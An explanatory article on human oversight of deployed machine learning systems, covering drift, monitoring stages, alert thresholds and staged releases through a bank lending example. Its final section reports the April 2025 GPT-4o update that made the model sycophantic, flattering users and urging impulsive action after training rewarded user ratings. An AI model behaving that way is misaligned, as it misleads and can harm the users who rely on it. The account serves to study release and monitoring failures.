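# Human oversight of deployed machine learning systems: monitoring, intervention and the people who do it

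## Why a machine learning system needs people after release

Human oversight of a machine learning system means deliberately monitoring the system in use and intervening to reduce harm. It continues for as long as the system runs, because a model that passed every test before release can get worse afterwards even if its code does not change. Engineers, compliance staff and experts in the field where the system is used do this work with the help of software, which handles much of the monitoring. How much of the work still needs skilled people is an open question.

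A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by fitting them to past examples. A bank that makes consumer loans, for example, has records of what it knew about each past borrower on the day they applied (income, debts, time in current job) and whether they later repaid. Training finds the parameters that make the function best reproduce those outcomes. The model then estimates the probability that a new applicant will default, say 5 percent.

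Other software has to gather the applicant's data, put them into the format the model requires, compare that number with a limit and send an offer or a refusal. The score may also set the price of the loan. The American online lender Upstart, for example, says it prices approved loans according to how likely the borrower is to repay. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) counts all of this as the machine learning system, together with the people who run it and act on its outputs. The paper reviews 94 sources, 39 of them websites of monitoring tools, so its account of the field partly reflects the vendors' views. But the older engineering literature also defines the system broadly. The learned function is usually a small part of the whole, and much of the risk lies in the data supply, the settings and the code that joins the parts. If a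 supplier of income data switched from yearly to monthly figures without warning, the bank's model would keep returning probabilities, but it would score every applicant as if they were poor.

### Failure without an error message

Operators of ordinary software watch response times, availability and error rates. A machine learning system can do well on all of these while its predictions get worse, which Naveed and colleagues describe as silent failure. For example, a loan model returns a number between 0 and 1 within a second, whether or not that number is accurate.

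Two kinds of change can make it bad. Write X for what the bank knows about an applicant and Y for whether that applicant defaults. The probability of seeing a given applicant with a given outcome splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

Data drift is a change in the first factor, the mix of applicants. For example, the bank starts advertising to students, and the model now scores many people with short job histories, who were rare in the training data. It may still score them correctly. Concept drift is a change in the second factor, the relation between the inputs and the right answer. For example, applicants look the same on paper, but rents have gone up and more of them default. Suppose the bank lends to 10,000 people whom the model scores at a 5 percent risk of default, so it expects 500 defaults. If the true rate has risen to 8 percent, 800 will default, but the model will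 still score them at 5 percent.

In 2022, the chief financial officer of Upstart, an American consumer lending company that uses AI models, told analysts that delinquencies had been "unnaturally low for about 18 months" and had then reverted as the government's pandemic stimulus waned, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Signals Turbulence for AI-Driven Lending Models, and Lower FICO Score Borrowers*. A model fitted only to those 18 months would have learned a relation that was about to end. But a model made more responsive to the economy can overreact. American Banker described this problem in the headline *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*, after the company's results for the third quarter of 2025.

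To measure its credit model's errors, a bank needs ground-truth labels, the correct answers for past cases. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) estimates that these take 12 to 36 months to arrive in consumer credit. Until then, the bank can only compare new applications and scores with earlier ones. Solozobov tested what such comparisons can detect, using 1.37 million loans made over 11 years through the lending platform Lending Club. The test tracked the distribution of the scores, the distribution of the applicants' features, and two indicators of the model's confidence. When Solozobov artificially altered the features, the measures of features and scores changed. When Solozobov altered only the outcomes, none of the four measures changed in any period.

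The four measures could not have done otherwise, since none of them uses outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on the logic rather than a discovery. The result is still useful because no refinement of such measures will reveal pure concept drift, and the bank gets an early warning from them only if the applicants change along with the relation. Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express point out in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) that much of the research on concept drift has set this difficulty aside by assuming that labels arrive immediately after the prediction.

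Some labels never arrive. The bank does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. This can create a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data that later train it. If the model wrongly rates self-employed applicants as risky, the bank turns most of them away, the next training set contains few self-employed people who repaid, and the mistake persists after retraining. Interest rates can have a similar effect. A high risk score brings a higher rate, which raises the monthly payment, and a borrower who then falls behind appears to confirm the score.

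### Monitoring plus intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign and train people to do it, and it is effective when it makes harm rarer or less severe. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), gives a shorter version that places oversight "typically at runtime".

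Others define oversight more narrowly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) excludes the monitoring of system performance and engineering decisions, even where the same person does both jobs. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg told the Dagstuhl seminar that the European Union's AI Act also defines oversight narrowly, as a person supervising the system during its use who can stop it or override its output. The wider definition fits better when a model drifts, because a loan officer who reads one file at a time cannot see that the default rate behind a score has risen from 5 to 8 percent.

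Gaube and colleagues separate at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person checks single outputs and can stop or change them before they do harm. In their example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. At a bank, a loan officer would hold back an approval because the stated income looks wrong. Systemic oversight concerns behaviour over many cases. A developer at the hospital watches for drift and eventually retrains the model, as the bank's risk team would after comparing a year's defaults with the scores. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining, and a bank's might do the same after finding that refusals unlawfully disadvantaged one group. The layers depend on each other. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake can correct it in each case, but has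 to report it to the developers to get the model fixed.

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold, so assigning someone to a layer is not enough.

- **Causal power.** The person can change the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the committee can disregard the ranking. A broken stop button is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
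- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it through. Lack of sleep can remove this ability, and so can a job as dull as watching a fleet of self-driving cars in which nothing happens.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the counterexample of a racist overseer who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

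On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility for reducing the risk. So a bank that names a loan officer as responsible for the model's decisions, but gives the officer no means of changing them, has not made the officer morally responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn that this arrangement creates an illusion of human control.

The four conditions come from conceptual argument, not an experiment, and there is no scale for measuring them. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The list is therefore more useful for identifying missing conditions than for certifying that all four are met. The bank's risk team, for example, may be alert, well-meaning and free to withdraw the model immediately,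 yet lack epistemic access for a year because the labels have not arrived.

Employers strongly influence an overseer's self-control and intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, links self-control to stimulating tasks and autonomy at work. It also suggests that a satisfying job makes appropriate intentions more likely, though it will not stop someone with bad intentions. Conflicting duties undermine both. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must correct unfairness but also invite only the best-looking candidates. A loan officer with a monthly sales target faces a similar conflict.

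### Six stages of monitoring, and who carries them out

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the example bank. Because defaults take so long to show, the bank watches for late first payments as an early substitute.

| Stage | Work | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Choose the measures, a baseline and the limits of acceptable behaviour | The risk team takes last year's loans as the baseline and sets an alert threshold, the share of late first payments beyond which the software notifies someone |
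| Observe | Collect the evidence | Software logs every application, score and payment |
| Detect | Compare the evidence with the baseline | Late first payments cross the threshold |
| Notify | Tell someone | A message reaches the engineer on duty |
| Analyze | Establish the cause and how much it matters | The engineer and a credit analyst trace the rise to applicants from one new partner website |
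| Respond | Change the system | The bank stops automatic approvals from that website and retrains the model |

An alert is a notification, not a response, because it changes nothing in the system. Detection also does not establish that anything is wrong, since the late payments might have come from a postal strike. Software already does most of the detecting and notifying, while people still do much of the defining and analyzing.

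People in several professions do this work. Data engineers build and run the pipelines that deliver the inputs. Machine learning engineers train the models, release them and keep them running. Domain experts, such as the credit analyst in the table, know what a strange pattern is likely to mean. Product owners decide what result the system should produce, and compliance staff check whether it complies with the law. Splitting the work among so many people can leave no one clearly responsible. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers.

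### What engineers said about the work

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of these jobs from the inside. The researchers interviewed 18 machine learning engineers during the academic year 2021–2022, each by video call for 45 to 75 minutes. All 18 were responsible for models in live use, for purposes that included advertising, banking, self-driving cars and cybersecurity. Six worked at small companies, six at medium-sized ones and six at large ones. The researchers found the first recruits through their own contacts, so large firms and the western United States were overrepresented. In later rounds they sought out other kinds of company, though 12 of the final 18 engineers still worked in the West. They analysed the transcripts by grounded theory, a method in which researchers label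 passages, group the labels into themes and use the emerging themes to guide the next interviews. The main themes were in place by the sixteenth interview, and the remaining interviews confirmed them.

The engineers told Shankar and colleagues that keeping a model in service took repeated manual effort. Teams went on call in rotation, wrote rules by hand to block bad outputs and looked into alerts about data quality. The researchers had expected deployment and maintenance to be suited to automation and to need less human intervention than the earlier stages of data science.

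These companies had automated some of the work. Data pipelines ran on schedules, and many models retrained automatically. An engineer in cybersecurity said that daily retraining meant nobody had to worry much about a stale model. But retraining needs fresh labels, and an engineer at a small finance company reported that feedback was "always delayed by at least 2 weeks" and sometimes never came. A lender that waits a year for its labels would learn very little from nightly retraining about how this year's borrowers will repay.

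Eighteen interviews can show what the work consists of and which parts are difficult. They are weaker evidence that the work has to be manual, because the engineers were describing their own occupation and the study did not include a comparison with companies that had automated more of it. The interviews also predate most work with AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. Agents have given people more to monitor, since an agent can take an unsafe step and still produce a correct final answer. Agents might also be able to do some of the engineers' work, but interviews from 2021 and 2022 could not test this.

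## Choosing what to monitor, when to raise an alert and who must act

Before a system goes into use, the organisation must decide which harms to look for, which measurements would reveal them and what values are normal. It must then decide how far a value may move before the software sends an alert, who receives the alert, and what that person may do about it, including stopping the system. Each decision depends on the one before. The example bank has no reason to track late payments until it has decided that bad loans are a harm to look for, and it cannot set a limit for late payments until it knows the usual rate.

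Many organisations skip some or all of this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 23 percent of whom said they did not monitor their live systems. The researchers recruited mainly through social media and partly through a paid panel, so the 23 percent figure is only a rough guide to the industry.

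### From harms to measurements

A team that starts from the data it already has will monitor whatever is easy to count. The bank's software logs response times and every input, and the team could fill a dashboard with these and still not track any of the harm the model can do. The model might approve applicants who cannot repay, overcharge those who can, or refuse those who would have repaid.

Each of these harms needs its own measurement. Late first payments are an early sign of bad loans. To find overcharging, the bank can compare predicted with actual defaults at each price. If borrowers are charged for a 10 percent risk of default but only 6 percent of them default, they are paying too much. To find wrong refusals, the bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay, but it would have to accept some losses.

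A checklist makes the team less likely to forget a whole kind of harm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories. The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The right-hand column applies the categories to the bank.

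| Category | What it covers | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do default rates match the scores? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Does every applicant get an answer within seconds? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do loan officers understand the scores? |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Do brokers inflate incomes to get approvals? |
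| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Do refusals unlawfully disadvantage a group? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's welfare | Does the lending leave whole towns in debt? |

The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. Staff also read 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers labelled the workshop remarks by theme and revised the categories as they went. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are not quite verbatim. This design can show which problems practitioners run into, but not how common each one is. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues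 suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

A team can know the categories and still not know which numbers to collect. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee said. Others wanted standards to check their monitoring against, or asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. A general standard would be hard to write, because the right measurements depend on the use. One attendee complained that metrics were calculated differently for every use case, which made a shared monitoring platform difficult to build. The literature review by Naveed and colleagues found that people still choose metrics mostly by hand.

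Some of the most useful signals come from the people who work with the system. For a hospital, Gaube and colleagues list clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode the AI, reports of near misses and the rate of requests for IT support, alongside the usual error rates. At the bank, if loan officers suddenly override more scores, that could reveal a problem months before the defaults do.

### Technical metrics, product metrics and service-level objectives

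Technical metrics, such as the share of missing values, accuracy or response time, describe the data, the model or the servers. They are usually quick to compute and help engineers find the faulty part, but they don't show whether a change matters. The bank's advertising to students, for example, would shift the model's inputs a great deal but might do no harm. A problem can also leave a technical metric unchanged. The review by Naveed and colleagues gives the example of a recommendation model whose users become less satisfied while its measured accuracy holds steady.

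Teams also tend to choose the technical metrics that are easiest to get. Attendees at the NIST workshops brought up the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are readily available. This may be why only two of the 94 sources in the review monitored concept drift.

Product metrics measure what the organisation wants from the system, such as new subscriptions or profit per loan. In the interviews by Shankar and colleagues, experienced teams agreed on a product metric with business analysts, product managers or customers before the first release. One engineer thought many machine learning projects fail because they do not measure anything the organisation values. But when a product metric falls, it gives little indication of why. The bank's profit might drop because the model has got worse, or because a competitor has cut its rates. Ten sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues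 reported trouble linking technical metrics to business results, and only three offered any help with it.

Product metrics also reflect the interests of whoever chose them. The bank's profit per loan may rise if the model overcharges borrowers who cannot borrow elsewhere, and that figure excludes refused applicants. Rewarding staff for a metric makes this worse. NIST's attendees mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it.

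A service-level objective is a minimum standard that a team agrees in advance for a measurement over a set period. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends measuring the number of good events divided by the number of all events. If the objective is 99.9 percent over 30 days, the team has an "error budget" of 0.1 percent, so a service that receives a million requests in that time may fail 1,000 of them. Agreeing on the standard in advance settles arguments about whether a service is good enough. Shankar and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with an objective of 95 percent accuracy, whose pipeline is defined as broken when accuracy falls below that level.

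This works only if someone can tell good events from bad ones soon after they happen. The bank can do so for failed requests but not for scores. A model can also meet an overall objective while doing badly on one group of cases. Suppose it is right in 97 percent of 9,500 cases from established customers and in 60 percent of 500 cases from new ones. It gets 9,515 of 10,000 right and meets an objective of 95 percent, even though it is wrong in two out of five cases from new customers. A simple count also gives every error the same weight, whether the model wrongly refused a mortgage or slightly misjudged the price of a small loan.

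### Baselines and alert thresholds

Monitoring teams need a baseline to tell whether a measurement has changed, and attendees at the NIST workshops asked how to establish one. A recent period can be a misleading baseline if it was unusual. A lender that used the 18 months of pandemic stimulus as its baseline would have mistaken the return to normal for a failure of the model. A baseline that moves forward each month avoids this problem but can miss a slow decline. If late payments start at 3 percent and rise by 0.1 percentage points a month, each month looks much like the one before, but the rate reaches 5.4 percent after two years.

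The alert threshold is harder to set. An engineer at a large company told Shankar and colleagues that the problem was choosing the conditions that trigger an alert, not the alerting software: "no one knows how to set those predicate values".

Random variation depends on the number of cases, so an alert threshold that works for one product may be useless for another. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed, by drawing each day's cases at random from the same set of about 30,000 records. One of the detectors was the population stability index, a measure common in lending that compares how current and baseline cases are distributed across ranges, or bins. At the industry's standard threshold of 0.2, this detector raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150 cases, on between one and two days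 with 200, and on none with 300.

Much of this follows from the formula for the index. With 10 bins and a large baseline, random variation alone gives an average value of roughly 9 divided by the number of cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases, just below the threshold, and 0.045 for 200. So a bank that copies the 0.2 rule from its main loan product to a small slice, such as self-employed applicants in one region, may get alerts nearly every day. Low volume causes a similar problem for operators of ordinary software. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes a service with 10 requests an hour and a 99.9 percent objective, where a single failed request uses 13.9 percent of the month's error budget.

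Teams also have few examples of the faults they want to catch. They can estimate false alarms from plentiful ordinary days, but they need past faults to estimate how many a threshold will miss. If a system has 12 faults in a year, a threshold that catches 90 percent of them will catch about 11 and one that catches 70 percent will catch about 8, so a year of data is barely enough to tell the two apart.

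Even with perfect estimates, the team would have to weigh false alarms, which take up engineers' time, against missed faults, which mostly hurt borrowers and the bank's profits. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) therefore advises organisations to define how many errors of each kind they will tolerate. It also recommends resetting thresholds regularly, for example monthly or quarterly, and after events such as a model update.

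A threshold is hard to reset without knowing why it was chosen. Engineers at five of the companies that Shankar and colleagues studied through interviews said that staff turnover made their data checks hard to sustain. One engineer would set the limits by hand and leave, and a successor would struggle to interpret them. Suppose the bank's software sends an alert when late first payments exceed 4.2 percent. That figure could be from the worst month of last year, a promise to investors, or a guess someone made after a week of annoying alerts. The settings file contains only the number, so the new engineer cannot tell whether raising it is safe.

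A written record can prevent much of this. The checklist in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) includes a ticket for every threshold change, and a named executive and a deputy who are responsible for monitoring. To be useful to a successor, the record would also have to include which harm the check is for, what data the threshold came from and how many false alarms the team expected.

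There is a good case for automating more of this work. Software can replay a year of data and calculate how often each possible threshold would have raised an alert, which is better than guessing. Naveed and colleagues propose tools that would also draft a whole monitoring plan from a description of the system, its goals and the consequences of failure. Each recommendation would stay linked to the requirement behind it, so the reason would still be on record after staff leave. The tool would then adjust thresholds as engineers confirmed or dismissed alerts, and would sample cases without alerts to look for missed faults. Respondents to the 2025 survey chose automatic setup more often than any other improvement. Naveed and colleagues still leave final approval of the trade-offs to system owners and domain experts. The tool could show the bank the consequences of each threshold, but the bank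 would have to decide how many bad loans it will accept to save an engineer's time.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose the bank runs 200 independent checks every day, and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. On average this gives 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or 60 in a month of 30 days. Suppose also that there is one real fault a month, which the checks catch 90 percent of the time, and that it raises a single alert. The share of alerts that are real is then

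0.9 / (60 + 0.9) ≈ 1.5 percent

Real faults are so rare that engineers will find nothing wrong in more than 98 of every 100 alerts they open, even though each check gives the right answer on 99 percent of normal days. An alert is still informative, because it raises the chance that a particular check has a real fault to find on a particular day from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 68.

The bank could make the checks stricter, so that the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 percent and the detection rate to 70 percent.

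| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate per check per day | 1% | 0.1% |
| False alarms a month | 60 | 6 |
| Real faults caught | 90% | 70% |
| Share of alerts that are real | about 1.5% | about 10% |
| Faults missed in a year | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The stricter setting produces 54 fewer false alarms a month but misses 0.2 more faults, so it avoids 270 false alarms for each additional fault missed. If an engineer takes 20 minutes to dismiss a false alarm, 270 of them take 90 hours. The stricter setting is therefore better if missing a fault does less harm than losing 90 hours of an engineer's work. That may be true of a model that orders the articles in a newsletter, but it is unlikely for a loan model, where a single fault can misprice thousands of loans before anyone notices it some other way.

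This comparison assumes that someone looks into every alert. If the engineers are so tired of false alarms that they investigate only half of the alerts, the looser setting catches 45 percent of faults, compared with 70 percent for the stricter one. The looser setting catches more only if they investigate at least 78 percent of its alerts. A bank that wants sensitive monitoring has to pay for enough staff to investigate the alerts.

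The checks at a real bank would not be independent either. One late data file might set off 40 of them at once. The average number of false alarms would stay the same, but they would come in bursts. A real fault could also raise dozens of alerts. Grouping alerts that probably have the same cause reduces the work without making any check less sensitive.

The Bonferroni correction, a standard way to choose a stricter setting, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5 percent, the bank would allow each of its 200 checks a false-alarm rate of 0.025 percent. Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduces false alarms but causes more drift to be missed. However, the detailed false-alarm counts in the paper are the same with and without the correction, so the experiment does not show how large the benefit is.

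More data can reduce false alarms without a stricter threshold. In Singh's simulation, the index gave constant false alarms with 50 cases and none with 300. A bank that receives 50 applications a day could pool six days' worth to reach 300, but it might then notice a sudden fault several days late.

A noisy monitor is still worth having if missing the fault would do serious harm and checking an alert is quick, especially if the alert can wait. To separate urgent alerts from the rest, Google recommends tracking how fast a service uses up its error budget, which is the amount of error its objective allows. If the service uses 2 percent of a 30-day budget in an hour, which is 14.4 times the sustainable rate, the software calls an engineer at once. If it uses 10 percent in three days, the software opens a ticket to be handled in working hours. With a simpler rule that sends an alert whenever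 errors reach 0.1 percent over 10 minutes, a team with a 99.9 percent objective could get 144 alerts a day while still meeting it. The bank could likewise put a small shift in one input on a weekly list, and wake someone only if the model starts scoring every applicant as poor.

### Who receives the alert and who may stop the system

At one of the NIST workshops, an attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Others did not know who was responsible for monitoring or what the plan was once an anomaly appeared. They also said that employers struggled to hire qualified experts or train existing staff, and one attendee warned that a lack of expertise leads to "blind spots and overconfidence". Rao and colleagues collected these remarks without counting them, but the review by Naveed and colleagues suggests that the problem is widespread. Thirty of its 94 sources reported unclear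 responsibilities or missing skills, almost as many as reported trouble finding the cause of a fault.

The review recommends that organisations decide who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alerts, and who may change its settings or approve a response. At several firms in the interviews by Shankar and colleagues, one engineer at a time was on call for each model, usually for a week or two. This ensures that somebody receives the alert, but that engineer may not have the authority to stop a system that is earning money.

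Google's engineers agree beforehand on how to respond to a problem. *Implementing SLOs* says that every objective needs an owner with the power to choose between new features and reliability, normally the product manager in a large company. Google Cloud describes a policy that calls for stronger action as a problem gets worse. Automatic alerts first go to the reliability engineers, who call in the developers if they need help. If the 30-day error budget runs out and nobody has found the cause, the reliability engineers block new releases. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* similarly halts nearly all changes once a service has exceeded its budget for the past four weeks. Such a policy lets engineers act during an incident by showing that the budget is gone, without first having to win an argument with a manager.

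Blocking releases helps when a new release caused the fault. When a machine learning model's performance declines because the world has changed, a block keeps the outdated model in use and may delay its replacement. Someone therefore needs the authority to withdraw the model or restrict its use, for example by sending all loan applications from one website to loan officers. That person also has to be able to act before anyone knows the cause. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, 40 percent of respondents said that finding and fixing a problem took them from three days to more than a week.

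The authority to shut down a model is of little use if the organisation cannot manage without it. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) warns that health care workers who rely on language models may lose skills, which makes it difficult to take a model offline when it gets worse. If a bank no longer has enough loan officers to assess applications, it must stop lending when it withdraws its model, so the person in charge will hesitate to withdraw it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes questions that would reveal such gaps before release. Assessors ask an organisation's leaders who is monitoring the system, which risk thresholds are in place and what would cause them to shut it down.

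Stopping a system by mistake also does harm, since good applicants wait longer or go without a loan. If every alert in the looser setting above stopped the bank's lending, false alarms would stop it about 60 times a month and real faults less than once. So the threshold for stopping a system should be stricter than for notifying someone, unless a person confirms the fault first.

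## Releasing a model change in stages

A new version of a model can be worse than the one it replaces, even when engineers built it to fix a fault. Staged release limits the damage by giving the new version to growing shares of users, with a check before each step. Suppose rents have gone up and the example bank has retrained its loan model on recent borrowers. The bank first tests the new version on past loans, then runs it beside the old one without using its scores. If both checks go well, the bank uses the new version to decide a small share of applications and compares the two versions' results. It uses the new version for everyone only after this comparison.

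Ten of the 18 engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed described releasing changes this way, usually in one to four stages. Retraining ran automatically, but the engineers reviewed the results themselves and decided whether a version moved to the next stage. They also consulted product managers and domain experts.

### Offline tests

In an offline test, engineers run the new version on past cases that they kept out of its training data and know the right answers to. At the bank, they would compare predicted with actual defaults for all borrowers and for groups such as the self-employed. This reveals a general loss of accuracy and any specific fault that someone thought to test for.

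A fixed test set goes out of date, so many of the engineers kept adding live failures to theirs. At one small company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people read through once a week, and analysts then collected similar cases for the test set. If the bank's model wrongly refused several nurses because their night-shift pay arrived as a separate payment, a person would have to work out what the nurses had in common. Staff could then gather more applications like theirs and check every later version on them.

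An offline test cannot reveal a fault that is also present in the test data. A common example is data leakage, in which a model trains on information that will not exist when it makes real predictions. The bank's records might include the number of reminder letters sent to each borrower, which predicts default very well but is zero for every new applicant. The model would do very well on past loans and badly on real applications. The engineers told Shankar and colleagues that they typically discovered leakage only after release.

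The people running the test can also make mistakes. Because of a misconfiguration, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, 19 days after releasing the model.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version receives live inputs and the software stores its answers, but nobody acts on them. The bank would score each application with both versions and use only the old version's score. The leakage would show within a day, because the new version would rate nearly every applicant as safe. Engineers can also check response times and missing inputs, and a credit analyst can read the applications where the two versions disagree most. If the analyst cannot explain the disagreements, the engineer has good reason to hold the new version back.

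But when the two versions disagree, the labels that would show which is right may be a year away. Shadow running also cannot show how people will react. Applicants never see the new version's prices, so the bank does not learn whether good borrowers would turn them down.

Chatbots are harder to run in shadow because a user's next message depends on the last reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a substitute in which OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the old model's final reply and has the new model write another. Other models then check the new replies for unwanted behaviour.

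Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparable cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual test prompts, which it selects because they caused trouble before, were correct in 7 of the 13. The method's frequency estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but one behaviour of GPT-5.4 was 21 times as common as predicted. For that model, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

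OpenAI adds that the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### A small share of users, then everyone

Next, the new version makes real decisions for a few users. If the bank assigns it 5 percent of applications at random, a pricing fault will affect only about one applicant in 20. Random assignment also allows a fair comparison between the new and old versions, which is called an A/B test. A worsening economy would affect both groups, so any difference between them comes from the model or from chance.

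Companies in the interviews promoted a change only if it improved the agreed product metric. At one company, the product team validated every change, and full release required a statistically significant rise in the share of people who subscribed.

Giving the new version a small share of cases exposes few customers to its faults but provides little evidence. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loans a month, 500 of them with the new version, and 3 percent of first payments are normally late. If the new version doubled that rate to 6 percent, the bank would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from one month's loans, using the usual 5 percent significance level. A rise to 3.5 percent would take about 22 months to detect with the same reliability. Splitting the loans equally would cut this to four months, but would expose half of the customers to the new version. Teams therefore increase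 the share in steps, so that they can catch large faults while few customers are exposed, and smaller faults once the new version handles enough cases to reveal them.

Even a large comparison can miss harm that takes longer than the test to appear, such as defaults in the second year of a loan. It also cannot reveal a fault that both versions have, or a harm that registers as a success on the chosen metric. Full release exposes the rarest faults because the model handles more cases, so the team has to keep monitoring it and be ready to roll back to the old version.

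Retraining schedules in the interviews ranged from hourly to every few months. A team that retrains every hour cannot spend weeks comparing each version with the last. There is a strong case for letting software release routinely retrained models whose results stay within agreed limits, while people approve changes to the inputs or the training objective.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. As a joke, a user proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI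 Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

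The offline tests generally looked good, but none in the release process measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back daily. However, OpenAI's A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the training had just begun to reward. The good result therefore partly showed that the training had worked as designed, and was only weak evidence that the model had improved.

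OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each new version before release, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on that basis alone, and released it because the users who tried it had liked it.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the release |
| Friday 25 April | The release reaches all users |
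| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as it should. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that OpenAI restored the older version of ChatGPT's model for free users first and for paying users later on 29 April. The update had gone from its first users to everyone in about a day. Complaints began right away, so if OpenAI had spread the release over a week, it would probably have heard them while most users still had the old version.

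According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that OpenAI restored in the rollback was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test against that version could at best have shown that the April update was more sycophantic, but not that both versions were too sycophantic.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of the problems is qualitative. It also added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on checks by staff, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It now promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

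### When expert unease should stop a release

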